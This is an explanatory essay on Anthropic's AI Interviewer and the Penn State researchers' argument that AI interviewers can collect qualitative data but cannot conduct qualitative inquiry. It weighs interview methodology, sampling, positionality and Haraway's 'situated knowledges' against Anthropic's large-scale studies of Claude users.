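# Anthropic's AI Interviewer and the Penn State Critique of It

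## What a qualitative interview is for, and how the dispute arose

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that interviews people by text and helps researchers analyse the answers. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the tool had interviewed 80,508 Claude users in a week, and said it believed this was the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted. Three researchers at Penn State, Kelley Cotter, Ankolika De and Priya C. Kumar, replied in May that such a tool can generate qualitative data but cannot conduct qualitative inquiry, because inquiry needs human capacities that a model lacks.

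Anthropic (2025) announced the tool on 4 December 2025, together with a test on 1,250 professionals, and opened a public interview to existing Claude users for one week that month. It published the results of the public interviews on 18 March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. The critique followed on 19 May in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Cotter said Anthropic's framing had struck the three critics because it seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue) what qualitative research is". She added that qualitative researchers regularly encounter this problem in peer review and in conversation with colleagues.

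The critics dispute the words "qualitative study", not the number of participants. In a footnote, Anthropic names the two largest earlier studies it could find, the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of genocide testimonies and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" project, each with about 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* called Anthropic's claim about size plausible, though its headline describes the study as a survey.

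In an article that Social Science Space reprinted as *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) note that "qualitative" can describe either the material or the purpose of a study. Qualitative data is non-numerical material such as text, images or recorded speech. Qualitative inquiry is research into the meaning people give to their experience, in its context. Eighty thousand typed conversations are qualitative data, but whether collecting them amounts to qualitative inquiry depends on what one thinks an interview does. Social scientists were arguing about that decades before language models could conduct interviews.

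### One question, asked four ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know how schoolteachers feel about using AI to mark essays. (The teacher in what follows is invented, and so are her answers.)

In a fixed survey, the question might read "How comfortable are you using AI to help mark students' work?", with five boxes from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable". Every teacher sees the same words in the same order, so the researcher can report what share ticked each box and compare new teachers with experienced ones. But if a teacher ticks "somewhat comfortable", the researcher doesn't learn what the teacher meant by "somewhat".

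If an open text box replaces the boxes, she types, "Fine for comments, saves me hours, though I feel a bit guilty." The researcher now has her own words and knows about the guilt, but can't ask her about it.

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer plans the main questions but chooses the follow-ups freely. The teacher gives the same answer, and the interviewer says, "You mentioned guilt. When did you last feel it?" She describes a parents' evening at which a father thanked her for a kind remark that the software had drafted on his son's essay. Her guilt turns out to be about accepting thanks for attention she had not given, and has little to do with accuracy or cheating. But the next teacher says something else and gets a different follow-up, so the two transcripts can no longer be compared question by question.

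For a long ethnographic interview, the researcher might spend a term in the school, sit with teachers while they mark, and talk to the same teacher for an hour on several occasions. The researcher might see her close her laptop as the head of department walks in, then ask her about it the following week, a question that no list drawn up in advance could have included.

Edwards and Holland's *What is qualitative interviewing?* (2013) describes the usual textbook scale from structured through semi-structured to unstructured interviews, with qualitative researchers working everywhere except the structured end. It also adopts the sociologist Jennifer Mason's list of three features that qualitative interviews share: the participants exchange dialogue, face to face or otherwise; the researcher has topics to cover but keeps the structure fluid; and the researcher treats knowledge as dependent on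 the situation, so part of the job is to bring out the relevant context. The first two don't rule out a chat window, and the critics focus on the third. Anthropic's tool asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups, which makes it semi-structured in form, though its interviews, at ten to fifteen minutes, are much shorter than those most qualitative researchers have in mind.

### Guides, probes, codes and prompts

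According to Brinkmann's *Qualitative Interviewing* (2013), a research interview differs from everyday talk mainly in the planning beforehand and the analysis afterwards. The planning usually produces an interview guide, which is a written plan of topics, main questions and possible follow-ups. The guide can be a few headings on a card or a long sequence of carefully worded questions. Anthropic describes the guide that AI Interviewer drafts as "a strategy and list of questions".

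The important tool during the interview is the probe, a follow-up question that responds to what the participant has just said, such as "When did you last feel it?" Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues built and tested interviewing chatbots for *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2025). They regard thoughtful probing as the way a human interviewer gets rich material, meaning answers that capture how specific and complicated a person's situation is. An answer can be relevant and clear without being rich, like the teacher's line in the text box.

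After the interviews, the researcher codes the transcripts, which means labelling passages so that they can be compared or counted. The teacher's sentence might get the labels "time saved" and "guilt". Once every transcript is labelled, the researcher can read all the passages on guilt side by side, or report that 14 teachers out of 40 mentioned it. Steinar Kvale, a psychologist at Aarhus University in Denmark who wrote a great deal about interviewing, listed coding alongside other ways of working with interviews, such as reading the whole intuitively, condensing what a person said to its core meaning, and expanding on it with theory. Coding best suits very large collections because labels can be totalled across transcripts.

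A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, a fragment at a time. A chatbot is a language model set up to continue a conversation. A system prompt is the instructions given to the model before a conversation begins. Anthropic used one to give its tool the aims of the study and rules of good interviewing practice. A human interviewer gets much the same from training and a briefing, but can abandon those instructions halfway through if the conversation takes a more useful direction. The dispute is partly about how far a model can do that.

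### Collecting answers or producing them

Most people would probably say that an interview finds out what somebody thinks. On this view, the participant already has the beliefs and memories, and a good interviewer gets them out without altering them. In *Animating Interview Narratives*, the American sociologists Holstein and Gubrium (2011) give this view an unflattering name, the "vessel of answers" approach. It treats the participant as a container, the conversation as a pipeline, and whatever the interviewer adds as contamination.

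Holstein and Gubrium find the same picture of the participant, as a vessel to be emptied, in two books that look like opposites. In their 1974 guide to survey interviewing, Jean Converse and Howard Schuman tell interviewers to suppress their opinions and keep to their role. In *Creative Interviewing*, from 1985, Jack Douglas tells them to share their own deepest feelings so that the participant will do the same. Holstein and Gubrium observe that Douglas still treats the participant as a vessel, only a deeper and better guarded one. In the argument about AI, someone who says that people open up more to a human than to a machine may be right, but has so far claimed only that a human is better at emptying the vessel. Researchers can test that claim by comparing what participants tell each.

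Kvale illustrated the alternative with two images, the miner and the traveller. According to *The Power Asymmetry In Qualitative Research Interviews English Language Essay* (2019), an anonymous summary of his book *Doing Interviews*, the miner treats knowledge as metal buried inside the participant and tries to bring it up uncontaminated. The traveller walks with the inhabitants of a distant country, encourages them to tell their own stories, and goes home with a tale to tell. Cisneros-Puebla, Faux and Mey (2004), in *Qualitative Researchers—Stories Told, Stories Shared*, report that Kvale called this "wandering together with" the interviewee. Kvale (1988), in *The 1000-Page Question*, argued that interview statements are "coauthored by the interviewer", whose questions and way of listening help decide where the talk goes. He rejected the idea that interviewers pick up statements like small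 stones on a beach. Cotter and colleagues side with the traveller when they write that interviewing is not about "extracting ready-made insights".

Part of Kvale's position is easy to demonstrate. In *Ten standard Objections to Qualitative Research Interviews*, Kvale cites a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, in which people watched the same film of two cars colliding and then estimated the speed. The average estimate was 41 miles an hour when the question said the cars "smashed into" each other, and 32 when it said they "contacted" each other. This shows that questions change answers, which is a weaker claim than saying that interviewer and participant make the answer together. The result is also consistent with the view that participants are vessels of answers. On that view, a loaded verb distorted the viewers' report of what they had seen, and the remedy is a neutral verb.

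The stronger claim seems much more plausible for some questions than for others. A teacher knows roughly how many essays she marked with AI last week, whoever asks. But she may never have formed a view of what AI is doing to her profession, and if an interviewer asks for one, she will form it as she answers. Holstein and Gubrium think she draws on her own history and on the ways of talking that people around her share, and fits them to the occasion. One of Anthropic's main questions was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and probably few of the 80,508 participants already had an answer.

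Holstein and Gubrium named the idea in their 1995 book *The active interview*. They call every interview active, including a standardised survey, because both sides have to work even to appear neutral. The term therefore doesn't refer to a particular technique, though readers easily take it that way. Holstein and Gubrium want researchers to study how an answer came about as closely as its content. They also expect the same person to give different answers on different occasions, and they don't treat the differences as errors.

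An interview conducted by a language model is therefore active too, because the model's questions shape the answers as a person's would. So the active-interview argument does not by itself disqualify AI interviewers. It does rule out reading a transcript, from an AI or a human interviewer, as an exact record of what people thought beforehand. A harder question is whether the interviewer has to be a subject in its own right. Holstein and Gubrium write of the participant working with "an equally subjectively animated interviewer", and the Penn State critique denies that a model can be one.

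### Why interview studies stay small

Interview studies usually have around 15 participants, according to *The Power Asymmetry In Qualitative Research Interviews English Language Essay*. Much of the reason is that somebody has to find the participants, sit through each conversation, transcribe it and read it. Cuevas and colleagues note that large-scale interview studies can take years.

Researchers can conduct more interviews than they can read closely. The title of Kvale's 1988 article comes from a question he used to get at workshops from researchers who had collected 1,000 pages of transcripts and wanted a method for analysing them. His advice was never to get into that position. A thousand pages is 30 to 40 hours of interviews, which he thought was too much to survey as a whole or interpret in any depth. The likely result was a superficial analysis cut short by a deadline. He suggested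 that fewer interviews might have been enough, or that a questionnaire might have served the purpose better.

He also wanted much of the interpreting to happen during the conversation, with the interviewer saying back what she took an answer to mean and letting the participant correct her. In his strong version, "the ideal interview is already analyzed when the tape recorder is shut off". Because the interviewer does this analysis herself, she can interview only a limited number of people this way.

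Interview studies are small partly by design. Edwards and Holland describe theoretical sampling, in which researchers choose the next participants based on what earlier ones have told them. If three teachers bring up the head of department, the next interview is with a head of department. Anthropic invited existing users all at once and closed the study after a week, which left little room to choose participants this way. Kvale thought the right number of participants depended entirely on the purpose, such as about 1,000 to predict a national election or one to understand how that person experiences the world. He complained that interview studies between those sizes tended to have too few subjects for statistics and too many for penetrating interpretation.

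AI interviewers are supposed to ease the trade-off between depth and scale. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2025) contrasts structured surveys, which reach many people but give them little chance to use their own words, with conversational interviews, which go deeper but consume far more resources. Anthropic says its method "bridges the typical tradeoff in qualitative research between depth and volume". It certainly reduces the cost of asking the questions, since no team of human interviewers could hold 80,000 conversations in 70 languages in a week at any ordinary cost.

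At the advertised ten to fifteen minutes each, 80,508 interviews come to roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours, several hundred times the amount Kvale considered too much. People type more slowly than they talk, so the difference is probably smaller in words than in hours, but a small research team still could not read all the transcripts closely. Anthropic therefore had Claude do most of the reading as well as the interviewing. Classifiers built on the model sorted each conversation into categories, and the model selected representative quotations.

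## Anthropic's tool and the case for it

Before it had an interviewer, Anthropic studied its users mainly through their chats. Its tool for this, which Anthropic (2026) calls Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), has Claude sort very large numbers of conversations into categories. Researchers see the categories and their sizes but never the conversations. The tool can show that people often ask Claude to draft emails, but not what they do with the emails afterwards or whether they hide the help from their colleagues. In its December 2025 post, Anthropic said it wanted to ask people directly, partly for feedback to improve its products and partly because it considers how people interact with AI "one of the great sociological questions of our time".

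### How a study runs

Human researchers start by setting the goals. For the test on professionals, they wrote a system prompt containing their hypotheses about each group of participants and the good practices for planning interviews that they had worked out with Anthropic's user research team. Claude then drafted an interview guide with the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edited it. The guide had to keep hundreds of interviews on the same research questions while still letting participants digress.

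Claude conducted the conversations using a second system prompt on how to interview well. Each participant typed to Claude in a chat window for 10 to 15 minutes, with no researcher present, and Claude decided as it went which answers to follow up. In a later description of the tool, Anthropic adds that Claude interviews participants in their own language, which is how a small team could work in 70 languages.

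For the analysis, Claude uses the guide and the transcripts to answer the research questions, with quotations. A separate AI tool looks for themes that nobody planned for and counts how many participants raised each one. Researchers check and interpret the results.

Anthropic has published some of its instructions and only described others. The December post includes the research goal for each group. The goal for scientists, for example, covers how they use AI now, how far they trust it and what keeps them from using it more. The post doesn't include the text of either system prompt. It also omits the hypotheses for each group, apart from a general expectation that creatives and scientists would show distinct patterns of use and concern. For the public study, Anthropic quotes the main questions in its article and gives more detail on methods in an appendix. An appendix to Anthropic's *What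 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) gives examples of the prompts that Claude used to classify answers.

The hypotheses probably matter most. If the researchers had told Claude that they expected creatives to feel judged by their peers, Claude might have asked more about judgement, and a high count of creatives who mentioned it would be weaker evidence about creatives. Readers can partly check this because Anthropic released the test transcripts, which show what Claude asked but not why.

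### One interview from beginning to end

A participant writing as austegard.com published his whole conversation from the public study as *My interview with the Claude AI Interviewer*. Claude introduced itself as an AI and suggested he dictate his answers if he preferred not to type. It began with an easy question about his last use of a chatbot, which had been to search 750 forum messages to find out whether some software could run entirely on his own device. Then it asked what he would have AI do for him, in any part of his life, if he could wave a magic wand. He wished for a "co-brain" that would remember and connect all his ideas, and for someone to do the dishes and the laundry. Claude asked what larger hope lay behind the co-brain, and he replied that he wanted to follow through on ideas he currently loses to a poor memory.

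The most useful follow-up came later. Claude asked whether AI might develop in ways contrary to his vision, and he described technical designs for AI memory that he found promising, which didn't answer the question. An open text box would have recorded only that reply, but Claude acknowledged the designs, said it wanted to be sure it understood what could go wrong, and asked again. This time he talked about political censorship, flattery and commercial pressure. When Claude asked why the character of such an AI mattered so much to him, he compared having a co-brain to a marriage.

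Other moments went less well. Claude summarised his complaints about its memory feature and asked, "Does that sound right?", which is the kind of check Kvale recommended. But it asked the next main question immediately, and he answered only that one. Near the end, Claude asked whether it had missed anything. He raised the economic and political consequences of AI, and compared the workers it displaces to coal miners. A human interviewer with time to spare might have pursued this new subject, but Claude thanked him and closed the interview. By a rough count, it had asked five planned questions and four follow-ups.

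Either Claude also changed the wording of the main questions, or Anthropic tidied them for publication. Anthropic gives one of them as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" Claude asked the austegard.com interviewee to describe a time when AI had felt like a step towards his vision, which presumes that there was one. He disagreed anyway. But 81% of participants told Claude that AI had taken a step towards their vision, and wording like this might have led some of them to say yes. One transcript can't show how often Claude worded the question that way.

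### The test on 1,250 professionals

For the test, Anthropic recruited 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, plus 125 creatives and 125 scientists. It added the last two groups because AI's role in their work is contested and changing fast. It found all the participants through crowdwork platforms, websites where people do small online tasks for pay, and required them to have a main job other than crowdwork. The largest groups among the 1,000 worked in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts, design and media (14%). Nearly half the creatives were writers, and the scientists came from more than 50 disciplines. Participants also filled in a survey, so some published figures come from tick-box answers and others from an AI tool's count of what people mentioned in the interviews.

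In the survey, 86% of the general group said AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using it at work. One fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and doesn't tell anyone about their own work process.

All 125 creatives said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many also described cases where they had not. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". If researchers had used a tick-box question about control, they would probably not have learned about these cases.

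A third finding came from comparing the interviews with the chat logs. Anthropic calls AI use augmentation when a person and the AI work on a task together, and automation when the AI does the task. In the interviews, 65% of participants described their own use as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found 47% augmentation and 49% automation. People may like to think they are more involved than they are, or they may rework Claude's output after closing the chat, which the logs would miss. The two samples also consisted of different people, some of whom may use other companies' AI for certain tasks, and the interview figures count people while the log figures count tasks. The gap therefore doesn't show that anyone misdescribed their own work.

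### The public study and the claim to be the largest

Anthropic ran the second study inside Claude.ai. For a week in December 2025, a pop-up invited people to take part if they had a Free, Pro or Max account at least two weeks old. This excluded anyone who had Claude only through an employer's plan. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, Anthropic used Claude to filter 112,846 responses down to the 80,508 it analysed, which would mean it set aside more than a quarter of them.

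Anthropic counts about 23,000 participants in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total, but only about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Claude asked participants what they would want from AI, whether AI had taken a step towards it, and what kind of AI development would go against it.

The claim to be the largest qualitative study is based on the number of participants, compared with roughly 60,000 in each of the two earlier projects. The Next Web gives a slightly lower figure for one of them, the Shoah Foundation's archive, of roughly 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies, which would widen Anthropic's lead. But the archive almost certainly holds more hours of interviews. Even if Anthropic's interviews ran to the full 20,000 hours, the archive would exceed that if its testimonies averaged more than about 23 minutes, and people who have lived through a genocide surely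 need longer than that to tell their story.

The claim also depends on the word "qualitative". Anthropic called the interviews a "survey" when its economists reused them in April 2026. For a survey, 80,508 responses would be a good number but hardly a record. At about the same time as the interviews, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov put fixed questions to 51,993 Americans. On its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic makes the safer but weaker claim that this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study "of its kind".

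### Why Anthropic thinks the interviews are worth having

The fact-checker who kept quiet is an example of what Anthropic was missing. That person's chat logs would show the checking but probably nothing about the colleague. Logs would probably also miss that the interpreter in the test expected AI to replace most interpreters and was already preparing to change trades. If people's plans and worries matter to how a company should build AI, someone has to ask about them.

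People could do the interviews, but Anthropic points out that even 1,250 would have been "expensive and time-consuming" by ordinary methods. Five interviewers who each held eight short conversations a day would finish the test in about six weeks. A well-funded project could afford that, though using Claude saved money. The public study would take the same team about eight years, and they would need to speak 70 languages between them, so Claude made that study possible.

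The method also suits some people whom interviewers seldom reach or would struggle to interview. Anthropic writes that it doesn't usually hear from the truck drivers, butchers and small business owners who took part. One participant, an office worker in Ukraine, is mute and had built a text-to-speech program with Claude's help. A typed interview is easier for such a person than a spoken one. Other participants wrote from war zones, where it would be hard to keep an appointment with an interviewer.

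Anthropic emphasizes the tool's follow-up questions most. It believes it can learn what people do with AI from surveys and usage data, and that open-ended interviews help explain why. Many participants began by talking about productivity and moved on to life outside work when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible for them. People who wanted AI to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. A white-collar worker in Colombia said AI had "allowed me to cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Knowing this helps a company design such tools, because an assistant that suggests the next task might suit someone who wants to do more work but not someone who wants to be home by six.

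Anthropic writes that the wish for automated email became, "in actuality", a wish for family time, as though the second answer were the real one. Holstein and Gubrium would be more careful. If Claude asks about a larger hope, people will try to supply one, and time with family is an easy hope to admit to. But not everyone moved in that direction. The man who wanted a co-brain got the same follow-up and kept talking about his own abilities. Even with the follow-ups, the largest category of wish was doing better work, at 19% of participants, compared with 11% for free time. With a study this large, Anthropic could omit the follow-up for a few thousand randomly chosen people and compare the answers. That would show how much the question changes people's answers, but not which answer is truer.

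### The limits Anthropic conceded

Anthropic listed eight limitations of the tool in December 2025. One is that it works only in text and "can't read tone of voice, facial expressions, or body language", so it may miss cues that change what a statement means. The teacher who types that she feels "a bit guilty" could be laughing or close to tears, but Claude would receive only the words, even if she dictated them.

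Participants also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which may have changed how willing they were to talk or what they said. The crowdworkers may have had more experience with AI than other workers, or a better opinion of it, and most were in Western countries.

The other four limitations would apply to human interviewers as well. The interviews recorded a single moment, people misreport their own behaviour, their reports can't show that AI caused a gain in productivity, and different researchers might read the same transcripts differently. On the last point, Anthropic comes fairly close to its later critics. It wrote that its analysis reflects "our own interests and perspectives as researchers", though it doesn't specify these in its list of limitations.

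The public study largely corrected the Western bias but replaced one selection problem with another. Anthropic acknowledged that the participants were active Claude users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. The YouGov survey, which included people who don't use AI, gives some idea of how much that can matter. Anthropic reports that 70% of non-users worried about job loss, compared with 54% of people who use AI at work every day. Anthropic also noted that Claude asked about hopes before concerns, so participants may have dwelt on the positive and put in less effort towards the end.

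### Who can use it

Social scientists mostly cannot use the tool for their own research, although Anthropic calls the public study "a new form of social science" and the dispute is about how social scientists should work. According to Anthropic, the tool runs on personal Claude accounts and is not available in Claude for Work or through the API, the interface that lets programmers build on Claude. The published studies are Anthropic's own, and a sociologist with a personal account might be invited to an interview but has no public way to set one up.

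Anyone can read the 1,250 transcripts from the test. For interviews held since late March 2026, Anthropic says it may share responses with selected researchers and journalists, depending on what each participant has agreed to.

Anthropic did run a pilot for outside researchers in spring 2026, but with a different tool, Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published in August, describes how research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies for it. A researcher poses a question about users' chats with Claude, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answers it for each chat. In the pilot, this covered roughly 250,000 chats per group. The groups saw only the resulting categories and percentages, but they could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.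 Anthropic limited its right of review to user privacy, possible misuse, its own confidential information and accuracy.

The Oxford group wanted to know how people feel while using Claude, but it interviewed no one and had to work from categories that Claude drew from the chats. Anthropic had built the interviewer because chats were a poor guide to people's feelings about AI. A social scientist who wants to use an AI interviewer has to look elsewhere or build one, as Cuevas and colleagues did.

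### Later studies

Anthropic has continued to use the tool for its own research. The first new results came in April 2026, when its economists reanalysed interviews from the public study to see who worried about losing work to AI. Claude hadn't asked participants directly about their occupation or career stage, so the economists had Claude infer both from what people mentioned. They warned that some of these inferences could be wrong, and Anthropic recommended confirming the findings with structured surveys that ask about these topics directly.

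On the same day, Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey about AI and work, conducted through Anthropic Interviewer. Each month it invites a small random group of Claude users, rather than issuing an open call as it did in December. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results, from about 9,700 people. Many of the questions had fixed answers. For instance, people chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", to say how much of their work AI could do, and close to six in ten chose a higher band for the following year than for today. Answers to open questions gave some of the reasons. Of the people who thought they were likely to lose their jobs, 38% attributed this to AI.

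This is much closer to a survey with text boxes than to the conversation about the co-brain. But it fixes a weakness of the 2025 test, which compared what one group said with what another group did. This time, Anthropic linked each person's answers to up to 20 of that person's own Claude sessions. People who handed over the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, though Anthropic says it can't entirely rule out that they were enthusiasts to begin with. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample.

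In March Anthropic had also promised a study that would interview a small subset of users over time about whether Claude was making their lives better. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 December, is probably that study. It covers about 2,000 Claude users, whose wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly answered the Penn State critics. About three weeks after their article, Anthropic again described the interviews as "a global qualitative study of 81,000 Claude users" in its report on the YouGov survey.

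## The Penn State argument that AI interviewers produce data, not meaning

The three critics study digital technology using qualitative methods, which they also teach. Cotter and Kumar are assistant professors in Penn State's Department of Human-Centered Computing and Social Informatics, and De is a doctoral candidate in informatics. In earlier work they examined how parents, children and teachers deal with digital privacy, and how influencers, activists and ordinary users make sense of social media algorithms. Anthropic's tool does something close to their own job, so they have a stake in the debate. They would probably acknowledge that, since declaring one's stake is one of the things they think the tool can't do.

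The Conversation headlined the article by Cotter and colleagues with the claim that AI interviewers "can produce only data, not meaning". In the text, the researchers make a narrower claim, that using such a tool can generate qualitative data but "is not the same as conducting qualitative inquiry". That is easier to defend than the headline, because the man who told Claude that having a co-brain would be like a marriage plainly meant something by it, and anyone who reads his transcript can try to work out what he meant.

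The critics don't number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Qualitative inquiry explores the meaning that people give to their experiences, in context.
2. An interviewer who does this needs to hold a flexible conversation, bring a personal standpoint to it, reflect on how that standpoint affects the study, and feel empathy.
3. An AI interviewer can do none of these things.
4. So an AI interviewer can generate qualitative data but cannot conduct qualitative inquiry.

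The critics accept that AI tools can support social science research, though they don't say which uses they mean. They also accept that Anthropic's tool lets researchers collect data at a scale and speed nobody has managed before. Fadi Najadat, a reader who commented on Social Science Space's reprint, agreed with them about empathy and positionality but asked what researchers should do when a study requires thousands of interviews in many countries and languages. The critics could answer that a study of meaning seldom requires thousands. Anthropic needed large numbers to learn what share of its users hope for more free time, but it needed a longer talk with the office worker in Colombia to learn what an evening of cooking meant to that person.

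### What the critics think an interviewer needs

The critics begin with the flexibility of qualitative interviewers, who change their questions as they learn and respond to a participant's tone and manner as well as the words. Researchers who collect numbers instead try to hold conditions steady, so that they can rule out other explanations for what they find. In *The Craft of Interviewing*, Matthews and Smith similarly describe the interview as a bodily and social activity in which the dialogue emerges as people talk. The Penn State critics say that Claude has no such conversation and merely "executes a series of tasks".

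Positionality is the way a researcher's identity, history and relation to participants shape the research. The critics compare it to a set of lenses, such as race, gender, beliefs and life circumstances, which make a researcher an insider to some groups and an outsider to others. The lenses affect which questions she asks, which answers she follows up and how she interprets them. They also affect the participant. In the critics' example, someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt and public assistance with an interviewer who grew up poor too.

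In *Three in a Room*, Harris (2015) describes interviewing people who injected drugs or lived with hepatitis C. Harris had injected drugs for a decade and had hepatitis C for the first three years of the research. Participants often asked about this history, and Harris told them. Sometimes they could already see it from the marks on Harris's arms. Anthropic could instruct Claude to talk like someone with that past, but Claude would then be deceiving the participant. The critics add that participants may find an assumed persona alienating and answer differently because of it.

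Reflexivity is a researcher's continuing examination of how their own assumptions and choices affect a study. The critics give the example of their own interviews with students. Because they are also professors, they ask themselves what students might hold back from a professor, and whether being professors affects how they interpret what students do say. They tell readers about these possible influences so that readers can judge how far to trust the findings and where else they might apply. They regard a researcher's viewpoint as an asset in producing meaning, and they don't expect to eliminate bias.

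In *Feminist Reflections on the Relation of Emotions to Ethics*, Gazso and Bischoping (2018) examine two moments in their own careers when they pressed participants to state something the interviewer already understood, because they wanted it on the record. The results were deeply awkward, and their duty not to harm participants conflicted with their duty to other scholars. The case supports the critics on reflexivity, since the interviewers noticed what they had done and published it. It also complicates what the critics write about common ground. They value the intuitive understanding that comes from having things in common with a participant, but an interviewer who understands without being told may leave nothing in the transcript for anyone else to check.

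The last requirement is empathy. The critics think a felt connection helps an interviewer notice when to leave a subject alone and later represent participants faithfully. They doubt a machine can have such a connection, or any of the experiences that would make one possible.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea that every researcher sees the world from a particular position owes much to the American feminist theorist Donna Haraway. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) sought an alternative to two views of science. Some critics of science treated every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power. Haraway found this useful against hostile science, but it left feminists unable to say that any account of the world, including their own, was better than another. She also rejected the older view that a scientist can describe the world from no particular position, which she called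 the "god trick".

She resolved the problem by thinking about eyesight. An eye is always in a particular place and sees only some things. She concluded that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", because people can hold someone accountable for a claim only if they know where that person was looking from. She was criticizing "unlocatable, and so irresponsible, knowledge claims". When professors tell readers that they were professors interviewing students, they are giving their location in this sense.

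Cotter and colleagues write that Anthropic's tool can present only what Haraway called "a view from nowhere". Her essay uses similar phrases, "conquering gaze from nowhere" and "the view from above, from nowhere", but not that exact one. It is the title of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which came out two years before her essay and which she doesn't cite.

In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) didn't tell people to give up their own point of view either. He opens the book by asking how someone with "the perspective of a particular person inside the world" can also see that world, including themselves, objectively. Brierley quotes this sentence in a talk named after the book. Nagel thought recent philosophers had overdone objectivity. He wanted it to exist alongside people's inner perspectives, and he warned that reconciling the two is sometimes impossible.

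The wording is a small slip, but Haraway's actual position is a problem for the critics. She called the unlimited view an illusion. If nobody can see from nowhere, Claude can't either, and can only appear to. The critics nearly say this when they warn that lacking a personal lens doesn't make a model neutral, because it can reflect common stereotypes and the outlook of the company behind it. But a model that reflects its makers' outlook does have a position. Haraway would probably object more to participants and readers being unable to see that position than to Claude lacking one. Anthropic could make it easier to see by publishing more of its instructions. The critics complain that Anthropic didn't specify which prompts or hypotheses lay behind the follow-up questions in the public study. Although Anthropic could never give Claude a human upbringing, it could disclose those details at any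 time.

Claude also had a relationship to the people it interviewed. Anthropic quotes a participant in South Korea who had talked to Claude during a difficult period with a friend, and lost the friend. The participant told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." If a human interviewer had been that confidant, the critics would surely expect her to disclose it as part of her positionality. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the tool "has no position in relation to the research".

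Haraway also put less weight on having a human body than the critics do. She insisted that all vision is embodied, but added that the body need not be organic. She drew lessons from the compound eyes of insects and the cameras of spy satellites, which each organise the world in their own partial way, and she hoped people would take care to learn how others see, "even when the other is our own machine". She also did not think that belonging to a group is enough to understand it. "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science", she wrote, and she credited critical positioning instead. An interviewer who grew up poor would still have to examine her assumptions about poverty.

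Haraway's argument therefore supports the critics more on reflexivity than on shared background. The people who aim a satellite are responsible for its pictures, because the satellite can't be. By the same reasoning, Anthropic is responsible for Claude's questions in these studies.

The critics close with a contrast between communion and conquest that comes from Douglas Ezzy, a sociologist at the University of Tasmania. In *Qualitative Interviewing as an embodied emotional performance* (2010), Ezzy argues that the emotional framing of an interview does much to shape what people say in it. Drawing on the psychoanalytic theory of Jessica Benjamin and Luce Irigaray, Ezzy describes how people can experience an interview as either conquest or communion, and reanalyses two earlier interview studies to illustrate the difference. An interview can therefore feel like conquest even when the interviewer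 is human. Ezzy thinks good interviewers need to be aware of their own emotions as well as the other person's, a standard Claude can't fully meet if it has no emotions.

How participants experience the conversation is a separate matter, which researchers can ask them about. After testing the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic asked participants to rate their satisfaction with the conversation from 1 to 7, and 97.6% gave it a 5 or higher. These ratings suggest that few participants felt conquered, but being satisfied with a conversation is much less than experiencing communion.

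### A model with a guide and an assistant with a guide

The critics argue against Claude's flexibility on the grounds that a machine "can act only within the parameters set by the system designers". But human interviewers also work within limits set by other people. A professor who hires a graduate student to interview 20 schoolteachers might give her a guide, spend an afternoon showing her how to probe, and tell her what the study is about. Few qualitative researchers would say that she isn't really interviewing the teachers.

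If the critics mean that Claude reads out questions written in advance, they are wrong about most of the conversation. When the participant who writes as austegard.com described his forum search, Claude replied that he seemed to be finding out whether the software could run without cloud services. Nobody at Anthropic could have written that reply beforehand. The next question, about the magic wand, came from the plan, but the graduate student would also have gone back to her guide.

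The critics may instead mean that training and instructions determine everything Claude writes. They describe AI models as using probabilities to match the way people commonly speak. That is roughly how a language model produces a sentence, but the sentence can still be the right question to ask next. The student's questions also have causes, including her upbringing, her degree and the professor's afternoon of training. Using the word "parameters" doesn't explain why her causes leave room for a real conversation and Claude's don't, and the critics would have to explain that.

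A better reading of the argument is that Claude can't change the study. After three interviews, the student may notice that none of the teachers cares much about accuracy and that all of them bring up the head of department. She can tell the professor, and together they can rewrite the guide before the fourth. In Anthropic's description, the research team finalises the guide before the interviews begin, and Claude then adjusts only its follow-ups. Anthropic doesn't describe any step where one participant's answers could change the main questions for the next. For people who think of inquiry as learning what to ask, this is a serious limitation.

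But Anthropic chose to use a fixed guide because it wanted hundreds of interviews to cover the same ground. A different team could have Claude review the transcripts every evening and propose changes to the guide. The professor could also forbid his student to depart from her guide, and the critics would then have to say that she isn't conducting qualitative inquiry either. They might be willing to say so, but their objection would then be to rigid guides, whether a person or an AI uses them.

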